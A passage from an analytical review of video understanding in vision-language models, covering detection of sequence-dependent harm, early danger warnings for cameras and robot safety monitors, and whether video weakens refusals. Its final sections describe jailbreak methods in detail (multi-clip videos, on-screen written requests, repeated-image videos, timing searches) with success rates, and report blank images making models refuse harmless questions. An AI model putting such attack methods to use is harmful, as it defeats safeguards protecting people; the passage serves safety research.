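The zeros in the right-hand column do not show that filters catch harm that comes from linking innocent elements. A clip counts only if the judge detects the harm, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected just 8.8% of the harmful videos in Wang and colleagues' temporal set. LTX-Video may also have failed to show the intended link, which is hard to do in about four seconds.

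To check the judge, the researchers showed 61 clips from the gap to 110 people. Each person saw the clips in only one form.

| What people saw | Called harmful |
|---|---|
| The original video | 70.6% |
| Eight stills from it | 59.8% |
| The video with its frames shuffled | 16.0% |
| The video in reverse | 12.9% |
| One frame | 9.8% |

People called about 5% of harmless comparison clips harmful in every form. The reversed clips are the best control because they contain the same frames and still move smoothly. The drop from 70.6% to 12.9% therefore shows that much of the harm depended on frame order.

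The wording of the researchers' question makes the single-frame result less convincing. They asked how strongly each clip showed the harm, but for most clips they described the harm as emerging only from the sequence of frames, so a person looking at one frame would almost have to answer that it didn't show the harm.

### What order adds to a meme

Memes can combine harmless parts into something harmful without any sequence. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give the example of "love the way you smell today", a friendly sentence that becomes an insult over a picture of a skunk. Their test contains 10,000 memes, including harmless versions of hateful ones with a different picture or caption, so a model that considers only the picture or only the text cannot do well. The best model in 2020 classified about 69% of the memes correctly, compared with 85% for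 people.

Newer models still have this problem. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, tested models on 659 harmful and 971 harmless picture-caption pairs that require no special knowledge. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect score is 100, six open models scored between 46 and 67, and GPT-5.5 scored 81. The open models usually described the picture and the caption correctly but often could not explain why the combination was harmful. Having them describe each part before giving a verdict raised their scores by 17.5 points on average.

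The same weakness can affect requests. *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (2025) pairs harmless images with harmless questions that become unsafe together.

The failure to combine harmless parts is therefore not specific to video. The school video is essentially a meme spread over two shots, and a single image with the pupils on the left and the pigs on the right would convey the same insult. Most cross-modal harm is probably similar, since a spoken joke about feeding time at the zoo would also work as a caption.

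Tests on still images can find this weakness if they include such combinations. But they cannot measure whether a model distinguishes drinking before a drive from drinking after it, because a picture of a bar next to a car does not show whether the drinking or the driving came first.

Video may still make it harder for models to combine the parts of a sequence. If half of Wang and colleagues' temporal videos were harmful, GPT-5.4 would score about 45 on Saha and colleagues' scale, far below GPT-5.5's 81 on captioned pictures. But these are different models, and only the video test required correct reasoning. A better test would put each video's frames in a single picture, numbered in order, and ask the same question. If detection rose sharply, the video format would be part of the problem.

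Giving a model all the frames at once and time to reason has not solved the problem for the models tested so far. Wang and colleagues gave each model all the sampled frames together, but Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, detected only 14.1% of the harmful videos. Step-by-step instructions improved detection, but the four models given them still performed well below the specially trained ones. On HarmVideoBench, such instructions added about two points for ordinary models and nothing for those that already reason at length. All the proprietary models in these tests have successors, which may do better.

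### Whether people agree on the harm

A model can only be wrong about a video if there is a right answer, and people often disagree about what is harmful. Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance. If raters agree on a share p of the cases and would agree on a share c by chance, then

κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Correcting for chance can greatly lower a measure of agreement between raters. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images, two raters agreed on 96.0% of the labels, but a chance-corrected measure of their agreement was only 0.56. One of the two labels was much more common than the other, so the raters would have agreed on about 91% by chance alone.

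Raters often agree only moderately on whether a video is harmful. For the 1,083 videos in *HateMM* (2023), raters had an agreement score of 0.63 on whether a video was hateful. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) cites an earlier score of 0.50 for sexism in videos, and *MexHat* (2026) reports 0.42 for sorting Mexican videos into hateful, offensive and neither. Many of these disagreements may be about severity. In a set of text posts that *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analysed, raters disagreed on 68% of the offensive posts but only 36% of the normal ones.

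The 96% in Wang and colleagues' study looks very high compared with these figures, but people had already removed videos that did not fit the definition, which probably excluded many doubtful cases. In Cao and colleagues' study, only a model had screened the clips, and people called them harmful 70.6% of the time. If every clip were equally likely to seem harmful, two people would agree on 0.706² + 0.294², or 58%, of them. They would agree more often if some clips were clearer than others. Neither study measures agreement on an ordinary sample of uploads, where unclear cases are probably more common.

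### The cost of flagging too much

A moderator could catch more sequence-dependent harm with a model that infers hidden meanings more readily, but the model would also infer some that are not there. On the social media videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 33% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the harmless ones. If one in 1,000 uploads contained such harm, those rates would produce about 330 correct flags and 41,000 wrong ones per million uploads. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, and checking every flagged video at a minute each would take almost 700 hours.

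The false-alarm rate for ordinary uploads is probably lower, because the harmless videos in the test were about similar topics to the harmful ones. But the test is too small to show that any model is safe to use at this scale. GPT-5.4 flagged none of the 122 harmless videos, but a model that wrongly flags 2.4% of harmless videos would also flag none of them about one time in 20. HarmVideoBench includes no harmless videos, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

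Some of the wrongly flagged videos would be valuable. A road-safety film might warn against drunk driving by showing a man drinking and then driving, and a biology lesson might cut from pupils to pigs to compare their teeth. To tell these from harmful videos, a model has to identify the purpose of the sequence as well as its content.

A model that pays too little attention to order would also flag the man who drives to the bar and then drinks. Some evidence suggests that this happens. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the frames of the clips from the gap, their judge still called 54% of them harmful, while a majority of people did so for only 11%.

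## Recognising danger early enough to warn

A moderator can replay an upload before making a decision, but a parent who relies on a nursery camera needs a warning before the baby falls. The model behind the camera has to use the frames so far to predict what will happen next, and warn the parent after the danger becomes visible but before anyone gets hurt.

### How the warning window gets used up

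*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the time available for a warning in 481 videos of accidents, from the first frame with enough visible evidence to justify one (r) to the first frame of the accident (a). In one video, a baby starts climbing the rail of a crib and falls about eight seconds later. In another, a vehicle ahead begins to brake, and a collision with a cyclist follows 1.5 seconds later. The median time was 3.0 seconds for all the videos and 2.2 seconds for driving.

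A warning helps only if three delays fit into the window:

w + c + τ ≤ a − r

Here w is the wait for the next sampled frame, c the computing time, and τ the time someone needs to act on the warning. At one frame per second, w averages half a second. The fastest of the 13 models that Zhao and colleagues timed, GPT-5.4 mini, had a median c of 3.5 seconds. If τ is one second, a typical case looks like this:

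| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The danger becomes visible |
| 0.5 s | The model receives a frame that shows it |
| 2.0 s | Last moment for a warning that leaves one second to act |
| 3.0 s | The accident happens |
| 4.0 s | The warning arrives |

The parent in the first video would get the warning four seconds before the fall, which is enough time only for someone close to the crib. In the cycling video, waiting for a frame and allowing one second to react already take up all the available time, so the model would have to answer instantly.

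The delay is longer if the system finishes each answer before it takes the next frame. The danger can appear at any point during a 3.5-second computation, so the average wait for the next frame rises to 1.75 seconds, and the warning arrives an average of 5.25 seconds after the danger appears. Running several computations at once avoids this but costs more. Zhao and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.7 would cost up to $12,000 a day for one camera. They assume 28,800 judgements a day, or one every three seconds, which is as long as the median window. In their test, the models judged ten times as often.

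An attacker could also delay warnings. Tang and colleagues found that, in simulated driving, altered video can slow models down so much that a human driver has too little time to take over. A test that checks only the content of the warnings would not detect such an attack.

### What a useful warning requires

Zhao and colleagues tested the models' judgement separately from their speed, because faster hardware and smaller models will shorten the computing time. They dated each warning to the last frame the model had received, however long the answer took.

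The benchmark contains 740 videos, 481 with accidents and 259 without. The safe videos come from ordinary driving, home and surveillance footage. The accidents come from driving (201 videos), daily life (201), industrial production (46) and healthcare (33). The driving and daily life accidents are real footage, while a video generator produced the industrial and healthcare ones. Every 0.3 seconds, a model received the last three seconds of video at ten frames per second, along with its own summary of what had happened before, and decided whether to warn.

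The researchers scored the warnings under four conditions, each stricter than the one before. The table shows four of the 13 models. Some of its figures combine the separate results for each domain.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any warning at least one second before the accident | 93.6% | 80.2% | 49.1% | 20.8% |
| Any warning in that time, but after the danger became visible | 81.1% | 74.6% | 34.9% | 18.5% |
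| The first warning falls in this window | 30.8% | 28.1% | 18.9% | 11.9% |
| The first warning falls in this window and names the right danger | 20.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| Safe videos with at least one warning | 82.6% | 46.7% | 30.5% | 14.3% |

A model that warned at every opportunity would meet the first two conditions in every video. Counting only the first warning removes this advantage and reflects how people use alarms, since a driver who has heard ten false alarms may not react to the next one. The last condition matters because a driver who is warned about a pedestrian may look away from the van that is pulling out.

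The highest score on the strictest measure was 20.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model may have had an advantage, because the researchers kept only videos in which both it and a Qwen model had classified the danger as foreseeable.

The strict measure may be too harsh on cautious models. Annotators who were unsure when the danger became visible chose the later frame, so some of the "premature" warnings may have been reasonable. But this cannot explain the alarms in the safe videos, because the researchers removed any video with even a slight hazard from that set.

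### Foreseeing harm or reacting to risky-looking scenes

Across the 13 models, scores on the strictest measure correlated at 0.64 with the share of safe videos that set off false alarms. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how readily they raise an alarm, and that none of them reasons about whether harm will follow.

The correlation between false alarms and correct warnings is weak evidence for this on its own. Differences in false alarms account for about 41% of the variation in correct warnings, and with only 13 models, the plausible range for the correlation runs from about 0.14 to 0.88. Models that are good at detecting danger would show a correlation too, just as a more sensitive smoke alarm catches more fires but also goes off more often when someone makes toast.

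The share of accident videos with a well-timed first warning stayed between 9% and 31% for all the models. The most sensitive models missed fewer accidents, but mostly because they warned before there was anything to see. In the driving videos, the first warning came too early 90% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 72% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7. In safe driving videos, Claude Opus 4.7 gave more than one warning per second, an average of 38.9 in videos that averaged 36 seconds.

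The same model did much better on videos from home and surveillance cameras, timing its first warning correctly in 56% of the accident videos and giving false alarms in 23% of the safe ones. For videos from one set of dashcams, the figures were 6% and 82%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home often looks unusual, such as open flames or a person appearing at 2:30 in the morning. Traffic before a collision looks ordinary until someone works out where each vehicle is heading. A model that reacts to how a scene looks would therefore do much better on home videos than on dashcam videos.

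The gap in well-timed warnings is also due to the length of the warning window, because a long window is easier to hit by luck. The median window was 11.9 seconds in the smart-home videos but only 2.5 seconds in those dashcam videos. But window length does not affect false alarms in safe videos, and these were also far more common on the road, even though the safe home and surveillance videos were longer on average. The researchers' explanation is therefore probably right for driving, but the results are less clear about how well the models understand danger at home.

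The models also often warned at the right time but misidentified the danger. In 37% of these errors, the model chose the wrong object of the right kind, such as a bus in the next lane instead of a car pulling out of a parking space. In another 34%, it chose the wrong kind of object. It chose the right object but predicted the wrong accident in only 8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of these errors to poor vision rather than poor causal reasoning.

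That division is too simple, because a model may see both the bus and the car clearly but fail to work out which will cause a crash. Researchers could test this by asking it to describe how each vehicle in the same frames is moving. If it describes the car's motion correctly and still warns about the bus, its vision is not the problem.

### Speed and judgement in household robots

A home robot may need a second system that stops it before it does damage. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video-language models could do this job. It used 438 videos, made with a physics simulator or a video generator, in which a robot does something dangerous. For each video, annotators marked when the dangerous movement began, when harm became hard to prevent, and when the harm occurred. A warning earned the full 100 points if it came after the movement began and at least 0.2 seconds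 before harm became hard to prevent. Later warnings earned less, and premature ones earned little or nothing.

The highest-scoring of the 16 models, InternVL3.5-8B, averaged 28.4 points. It warned in the best phase in 22% of the videos and too early in 54%. Claude Opus 4.1 warned too early in 67%, and GPT-5.1 in 38%. The benchmark contains no safe videos, so it doesn't measure how often these models would stop a robot that was acting safely.

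Pu and colleagues also built a system called HD-Guard, which combines two models. A small one checks each frame and labels it green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot immediately. A yellow label raises the frame rate from one to five per second and sends a few frames to a larger model, which reasons about them while the small model keeps checking new frames.

| System | Average delay | Score |
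|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.07 s | 18.0 |
| HD-Guard | 3.10 s | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni, a larger single model | 6.25 s | 19.4 |

HD-Guard was nearly as fast on average as the small model alone and scored better than either single model, but its delay varied widely between cases. When a robot drove toward a chair, the small model was enough, and it stopped the robot 2.3 seconds before the point of no return. When a robot put a sealed container into a microwave, recognising the danger required some knowledge of physics. The large model took 4.78 seconds and reached its verdict 1.9 seconds after the point of no return. The researchers argue that such dangers usually develop slowly enough for a late stop to help, which is plausible for a microwave but not for every hidden danger.

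In a third case, HD-Guard stopped a robot at roughly the right time only because a premature judgement took so long to compute. The robot began to move frozen food toward hot oil at 3.6 seconds, and HD-Guard stopped it at 4.12 seconds. According to the published log, the large model had spent 3.12 seconds on its verdict, so it had started from frames taken at about 1.0 second, long before the dangerous movement. Its reasoning was that the robot might be about to move a hot pot.

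This may be common. HD-Guard reacted 2.39 seconds early on average, and Pu and colleagues consider this useful for offsetting the 3.10-second delay. But faster hardware would shorten the delay, so the same judgements would stop the robot too soon.

Gaps between frames explain little of HD-Guard's low score. It scored 23.5 points when it sampled one frame per second after a yellow label, 25.0 at five frames per second and 24.9 at ten.

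### Telling a cause from whatever came first

A model can warn of danger without knowing its cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and brake lights would be a good enough sign of a collision if they rarely appeared at other times. But they appear constantly, so a model has to work out whether this particular braking will lead to a crash. It also has to identify the cause before it can tell the driver what to avoid.

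The post hoc fallacy is taking an earlier event for the cause of a later one. People make this mistake, and *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) found that text models do too. After training on statements about which event came first, Llama 2 models tended to infer that the first event had caused the second. Larger models made this mistake more often, but further training corrected it.

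*Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a video test that includes this distinction. In one video, someone pours milk into a cup and then adds hot water to a mug. The question is whether the person would still have added the water without pouring the milk. The correct answer is yes, because the second step does not depend on the first.

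On questions about neighbouring events like these, GPT-4o scored 9.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.1% and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B 54.6%. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on explanations of causes raised its score to 70.1%, so the weakness comes at least partly from training. The scores need some caution because language models produced the causal labels, and human reviewers agreed with about 90% of them. The scoring may also have required more than the right verdict, since 9.6% would be far worse than guessing if all the questions had yes-or-no answers.

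In *Perception Without Engagement*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the video at all when they look for causes. They gave 17 models a video and a written list of its events, and asked which of the earlier events had caused the last one. On average, the models named 33.9% of the true causes. When the researchers replaced the video with blank white frames, 15 of the 17 models named more of the true causes.

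The blank video is a strong static control because it removes all visual evidence while the text stays the same. The correct response was that the video showed none of the listed causes, but GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning answered this way only 11.4% of the time. Most models could describe the real clips well, so they seem to have detected the events but then answered from the written list.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The score does not penalise wrong choices, so a model could raise it by naming more events. A nursery camera also provides no written list of events, and without one a model might rely more on the video. The result therefore shows that text can displace visual evidence, but not that a model would ignore the video when the video is its only input.

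Models seem to find it harder to identify causes than to use them. *CaST-Bench* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on video questions rose by 20 to 25 points when they were given the ideal chain of causes instead of producing their own. In *MM-CoT* (2025), the most common error was choosing something conspicuous that had no causal role. This made up 44% of GPT-5's errors on video and 34% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's. The warnings about the bus in the next lane look like the same mistake.

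In *From Vision to Language* (2026), models scored below chance on questions about the order of events. They did better on questions about causes, possibly because causes are easier to guess without following the video. The paper suggests that the wording of the questions also lowered the scores on order.

### Newer models and human observers

*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent warning test, evaluated 12 models on live tasks that included warning of road accidents. GPT-5.6 Luna came first on accidents with 74.6 out of 100, but it averaged only 46.6 over all the tasks.

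A score of 74.6 does not mean that three quarters of the warnings came in time. A correct warning that is t seconds away from the target moment earns

e^(−0.05t)

so one that comes three seconds late still earns 86% of the points, although three seconds is the whole median window in Zhao and colleagues' videos. One that comes ten seconds early earns 61%. When early warnings earned nothing, the model's score on accidents fell to 56.4.

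The accident task also seems to contain no safe videos, since MMDuet2, a model built for live video, gave no warnings and scored exactly zero. On other tasks, it earned points for staying silent when nothing happened. A model that warned once in every video might do well on the accident task without being able to tell dangerous traffic from safe traffic.

Cui and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-VL-4B with data that included 600 examples of accident warnings. Its score rose from 41.8 to 87.6, higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's, when early warnings earned credit, but only from 30.9 to 32.9 when they earned none. The training mainly taught the model to warn earlier, or to warn once instead of repeatedly. Either could help a driver, but only a test with safe videos could show whether the model had learned to recognise danger.

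Raising the frame rate from one to two frames per second did not help here either, and lowered the accident scores of Qwen3-VL-4B and of JoyAI-VL-Interaction, another model built for live video, by about 12 points each.

There seem to be no published results on these warning tests for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. In *PaSBench-Video*, stronger models still faced a trade-off between detecting danger and avoiding false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a correct first warning in 14.3% of the accident videos and false alarms in 46.7% of the safe videos, compared with 3.1% and 12.0% for the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models may do better, but a higher detection score would be convincing only if false alarms did not also rise.

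The main results of all three warning benchmarks lack human scores, so it is unclear how far the models are from a careful human observer. The best human comparison comes from CausalVQA, a test of causal questions about real videos. According to the summary in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), leading models did much worse than people on it, especially at anticipating what would happen next or considering what would happen under different conditions.

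People would not time every warning perfectly either. When two annotators independently marked the *HomeSafe-Bench* videos, their times for the start of the dangerous movement differed by 1.09 seconds on average, and their times for the point of no return by 0.80 seconds. They could watch the whole video before deciding, so someone watching live would probably be less precise. Some of the models' timing errors are no larger than these differences between annotators, but such differences don't explain why a model would warn more than once a second during an ordinary drive.

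## Whether video weakens refusals more than still images do

A model can understand a video and still respond unsafely. For example, a user might upload a video of a man picking the lock of a stranger's front door and ask how to do the same. The model might refuse if the user typed the whole request or attached a photograph, but explain the technique when given the video.

At least four things could cause such a difference, and they lead to different predictions.

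1. The harm may emerge as the frames change, and the model may fail to follow it. If so, freezing the video or shuffling its frames should remove the difference.
2. Developers may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests with text and images but seldom with video. Anything in video format should then weaken refusals, even one picture repeated for ten seconds.
3. A video may contain more content, or more varied content, which distracts the model from the harmful request. The same pictures should then weaken refusals in any order, and as separate images too.
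4. If the request appears as writing in the video, the model may not notice that it is harmful. A typed request should then be unaffected.

These causes can combine, but only a failure to follow change over time would be a temporal blind spot.

### More frames from the same video

Video-SafetyBench pairs each of its 1,132 ten-second videos with one openly harmful request and one innocent-sounding one. Liu and colleagues tested 24 models, which on average gave harmful answers to 39.1% of the openly harmful requests and 67.2% of the innocent-sounding ones. Attack success rates averaged 8.6 points higher with video than with still images.

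The researchers also varied the number of frames from 1 to 64 for four large models. The table shows the figures they report for two of these models, along with the main results, which used 16 frames.

| Model and type of request | 1 frame | 16 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-72B, openly harmful | 52.0% | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, innocent-sounding | 66.9% | 74.0% | 77.2% |

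Adding frames adds content as well as change over time. One frame of the lock-picking video might show only a man bending over a door handle, while another shows his tools. When the request sounds innocent, the extra frame may simply show the model what the user is asking about, allowing it to give an answer specific enough to be harmful. This explanation is less likely for LLaVA-Video-72B's 20-point rise, because an openly harmful request already makes clear what the user wants.

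Liu and colleagues do not seem to have tested shuffled frames or a single repeated frame. Their 8.6-point result therefore measures the effect of video as a whole, and the temporal sequence is only one possible cause.

Adding frames also has a small effect compared with moving the harm from the text into the picture. With 16 frames, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave harmful answers to 41.3% of the openly harmful requests and 74.0% of the innocent-sounding ones, a difference of 32.7 points. Going from one frame to 16 added only 7.1 points for the innocent-sounding requests. A test with one still frame per video would have found most of this weakness.

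Liu and colleagues also note that models did worse on Video-SafetyBench than on four earlier collections of harmful requests with images. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's highest rate on any of those was 66.9%, the same as its rate on Video-SafetyBench with a single frame. The requests differ too much for an exact comparison, but video may not be the reason Video-SafetyBench is harder.

The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Liu and colleagues report 35.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on openly harmful requests and 68.7% on innocent-sounding ones. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports 26.6% and 33.1% for the same model on the same benchmark. The gap between the two types of request is therefore 33.5 points in one set-up and 6.5 in the other, so an 8.6-point effect from one set-up may not carry over to another.

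### Several different clips in one video

*Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the possible causes. Its test, MCV SafetyBench, pairs each of 1,460 harmful requests with a video of four two-second clips showing different scenes related to the request. The request is either typed alongside the video or written on the screen. Both versions use a cover story, so the results do not show how often models would answer a plainly worded request.

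All eight open models in the main test had their highest attack success rate with four clips. Going from one clip to four raised the rate by an average of 7.9 points for typed requests and 3.1 points for on-screen ones. For typed requests, the rise ranged from 18 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.3 points for LLaVA-Video-7B. With 1,460 requests, a difference of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

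The number of frames does not seem to be the cause. Doubling the frame rate from four to eight frames per second changed the results for typed requests with four clips by less than one point in each of four Qwen models. The extra frames showed the same scenes, so they added tokens but little new content.

Models overlooking writing in the video cannot explain the rise in compliance with typed requests, because they receive those as ordinary text. It is also a poor explanation for the on-screen requests, because a model has to read a request to carry it out. When given four clips, seven of the eight models carried out on-screen requests more often than typed ones. The exception was LLaVA-Video-7B, which Kang and colleagues suspect is bad at reading text in video. The other models seem to have read the writing without treating it as a request they should refuse.

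The researchers ran three controls, all with on-screen requests, on four of the models. The table compares inputs of the same length, except in the last row, which shows a single clip played once.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different clips | 80.3% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 50.7% |
| Frames from those clips as separate images | 50.5% | 58.0% | 46.7% | 32.8% |
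| A static video of the written request | 67.5% | 72.7% | 64.9% | 39.5% |
| One clip repeated four times | 63.8% | 54.7% | 45.3% | 28.4% |
| One clip played once | 69.0% | 72.4% | 64.0% | 49.9% |

The clearest result is the difference of 15 to 30 points between the video and the separate images. Both show the same scenes and writing, so the way a model receives the frames matters. Kang and colleagues use this difference in a defence that first checks one frame as a still image.

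The results for separate images also suggest that varied content weakens refusals only when it is shown as video, if at all. Going from 8 images of one scene to 32 images of four scenes did not noticeably raise the attack success rate in any of the four models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showing the same variety as video raised the rate by 11 points.

Some of the gap in this comparison could come from differences in image detail, because models often use more visual tokens for a separate image than for a video frame. Kang and colleagues do not report how many tokens each version used.

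### Whether moving video is riskier than static video

Kang and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to dynamic videos than to static ones, because the varied clips worked better as attacks than the static text. Averaged over all lengths, the clips led by about nine points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Video-7B, but by less than half a point on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B.

The comparison does not isolate motion, even where the lead is large. The static video contains only the written request, while the clips also show scenes related to the harm. The writing may also differ in size and legibility, because in the clips it shares the picture with the scene. Freezing one frame of a clip that shows both the scene and the writing would remove little besides the motion.

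The repeated clip is further evidence against the claim. Although it moves, its attack success rate was 4 to 20 points lower than the static text's on all four models. If motion alone weakened refusals, the clip should have done at least as well as the static text, unless its harmful scene made the models more cautious.

The researchers also compare the repeated clip with the four different clips and conclude that varied content makes models more vulnerable. The difference is 16 to 22 points, but most of it comes from repetition lowering the rate, not from variety raising it. On Qwen3-VL-8B, playing one clip four times instead of once lowered the rate by 17.7 points, while adding three different clips raised it by only 0.8. Variety contributed more than repetition only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

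It is unclear why repetition would make a model so much safer. The second showing might give it another chance to recognise the harm, but playing the clip a third or fourth time made almost no further difference. This pattern could also mean that the repeated videos differed from the single ones in some other way, such as how the writing appeared.

Additional clips had the largest effect on typed requests, but there are no such controls for those requests. There also seems to be no test that changes the order of the clips. Such a test might find no effect, because the clips show separate scenes on one subject and a model doesn't need to know which came first to understand the request. Even a large effect of additional clips would therefore not show that temporal reasoning is the weak point.

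### The effect of the format itself

Repeating a single image as a video tests the effect of the format more directly. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, report that doing this with a harmful image is enough to weaken refusals. Nothing changes in such a video, so the effect cannot come from a failure to follow events.

Repeating a picture as separate images seems to make little difference. In *DMN* (2026), one image-based attack succeeded in 20.2% of cases with one copy of the image and 20.4% with 20 copies. For another attack, the rates were 30.2% and 31.6%. The two papers use different attacks, but together they suggest that the video format matters more than the number of pictures.

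This fits the view that models have had too little safety training on video. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, say that models typically inherit their refusals from the language model inside them, with little safety training on images or video. *SafeVid* (2025) also describes a shortage of safety data for video and provides 350,000 training pairs to help address it. Neither paper shows what the developers of proprietary models train on. The shortage also affects images, so it explains a difference between video and images only if video has even less safety training.

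The format can also make a model more cautious. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank white image to different requests and measured how often models refused. The table shows the results for 100 harmless questions that touch on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Refused without an image | Refused with a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
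| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

The blank image also lowered the attack success rate for harmful requests by 5 to 18 points, but it raised the rate in two open models.

Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the time without an image and 86% of the time with the largest blank image. Input length did not explain the increase, because the rate was again 54% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with about the same number of tokens of harmless text. Adding many visual tokens can therefore make a model refuse more often.

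Blank images are a useful control because they separate the effect of attaching a picture from the effect of what it shows. A blank video could do the same for video, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues seem to have used one, so their results do not show how much of the effect would remain if the video had no content.

### Timing with the content held fixed

*TempJail* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the timing of what appears on screen can raise the attack success rate. For GPT-5, the average rate rose from 11% with equal timing to 71% with timings chosen by a search. If this result holds up, it is better evidence for a time-related weakness than any comparison between video and images, because the videos had the same content.

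The samples are small, with 50 requests from each of two collections. Within one collection, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. That is too small to explain a rise of 60 points, but it makes many of the paper's smaller differences unreliable. Two of the paper's tables also give quite different rates, 64% and 86%, for what looks like nearly the same set-up on the same model.

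Repeated tries are a larger concern. Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of five tries worked, and their search could test up to 30 timings. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2.3%, the chance of at least one success is 11% in five tries and 50% in 30. If a success during the search counted toward the final rate, much of the rise could come from trying more often. Extra tries could explain less of it if the researchers retested the selected timing without counting earlier successes, or if some requests almost never succeed. The fairest control would give the equal timing as many tries as the search had.

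Even a real effect of timing might not involve temporal reasoning. Different timings can change which parts of the text appear in the sampled frames, and in how many of them, even though the video's content stays the same. Researchers could check this by comparing the sampled frames, or by giving the model the same frames with different time labels.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The models may also fail to refuse because they do not understand the video. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *V-DEAL* on six open models, using eight frames from each of 5,020 videos from three benchmarks.

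| What the model received | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text only | 14.2% | 77.0% |
| Harmful text with a harmful video | 35.8% | 53.1% |
| Innocent-sounding text with a harmful video | 48.3% | 14.2% |

Adding a video to text that already contained an openly harmful request made five of the six models less safe. The exception was MiniCPM-o-4.5, whose rate of harmful answers fell from 24.7% to 20.2%.

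When asked to identify the harmful intent in a sample of 300 videos, the models did so at least partly in 90% of their answers. If the same share applies to all the videos, a failure to recognise the intent could explain at most about 10 of the 48 points in the last row. However, the models may not have considered the intent while carrying out a request.

*V-DEAL* includes no still images, so it does not show whether video weakens refusals more than they do. Other evidence suggests that the same gap exists for still images. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text, but to only 53.3% when it was in an image.

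Xiao and colleagues then inspected 200 of the model's failures. In 37%, the answer ignored the dangerous part of the input, while in the rest the model took it into account but raised no concern. In one example, it correctly identified a firearm and still gave advice on swapping its parts. Recognising dangerous content without refusing is therefore common with still images too, and an image-only test can detect it.

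### What the internal representations show

Several groups have looked for the cause in hidden states, the vectors a model computes for each token at each layer. Kang and colleagues plotted the hidden state of the last input token in two dimensions for harmful inputs that a model had refused, harmless inputs, and harmful videos with one to four clips. As the number of clips grew, the videos moved away from the refused inputs and toward the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the models represent more varied videos as less harmful.

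The plots do not prove this, because the harmless inputs also differed in subject and instructions, and any of these differences could explain the shift toward them. The researchers also describe the shift as general across the four models they plotted, but for LLaVA-Video-7B, additional clips raised the attack success rate by less than one point. If its hidden states did shift, the shift did not change its answers much.

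Wang and colleagues report that harmful videos resemble safe videos more closely than single harmful images do. They also found that models are more likely to refuse videos made of identical frames than videos with varied frames, which suggests that variety weakens refusals beyond the effect of the video format. The resemblance is harder to interpret because harmful and safe videos share a format.

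In *V-DEAL*, Zhang and colleagues measured the tendency to refuse more directly. For each model, they averaged the hidden states of inputs it had refused (r) and of inputs it had not refused (o). They then scored a new hidden state h by how far it lies in the direction from o to r:

score = h · (r − o) ÷ |r − o|

In all six models, harmful videos with innocent-sounding text had a lower average score than harmful text alone. This is consistent with the models refusing the videos less often.

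But the scores and the refusals do not always match. Given harmful text alone, InternVL3.5-8B had an average score of 3.7 and refused 83% of requests. Adding a harmful video raised the score to 30.2, but the refusal rate fell to 53%. A higher score should have meant more refusals, so the score must also measure something else.

The format of the input is a likely candidate. Suppose r is (4, 0) and o is (0, 0), so the score is the first number of the hidden state. If every video adds 3 to that number, a harmless video will score 3. D'Incà and colleagues found a similar effect with images. Safe and unsafe images both lay in the refusal direction. Subtracting the average hidden state for plain coloured images separated the two groups much better.

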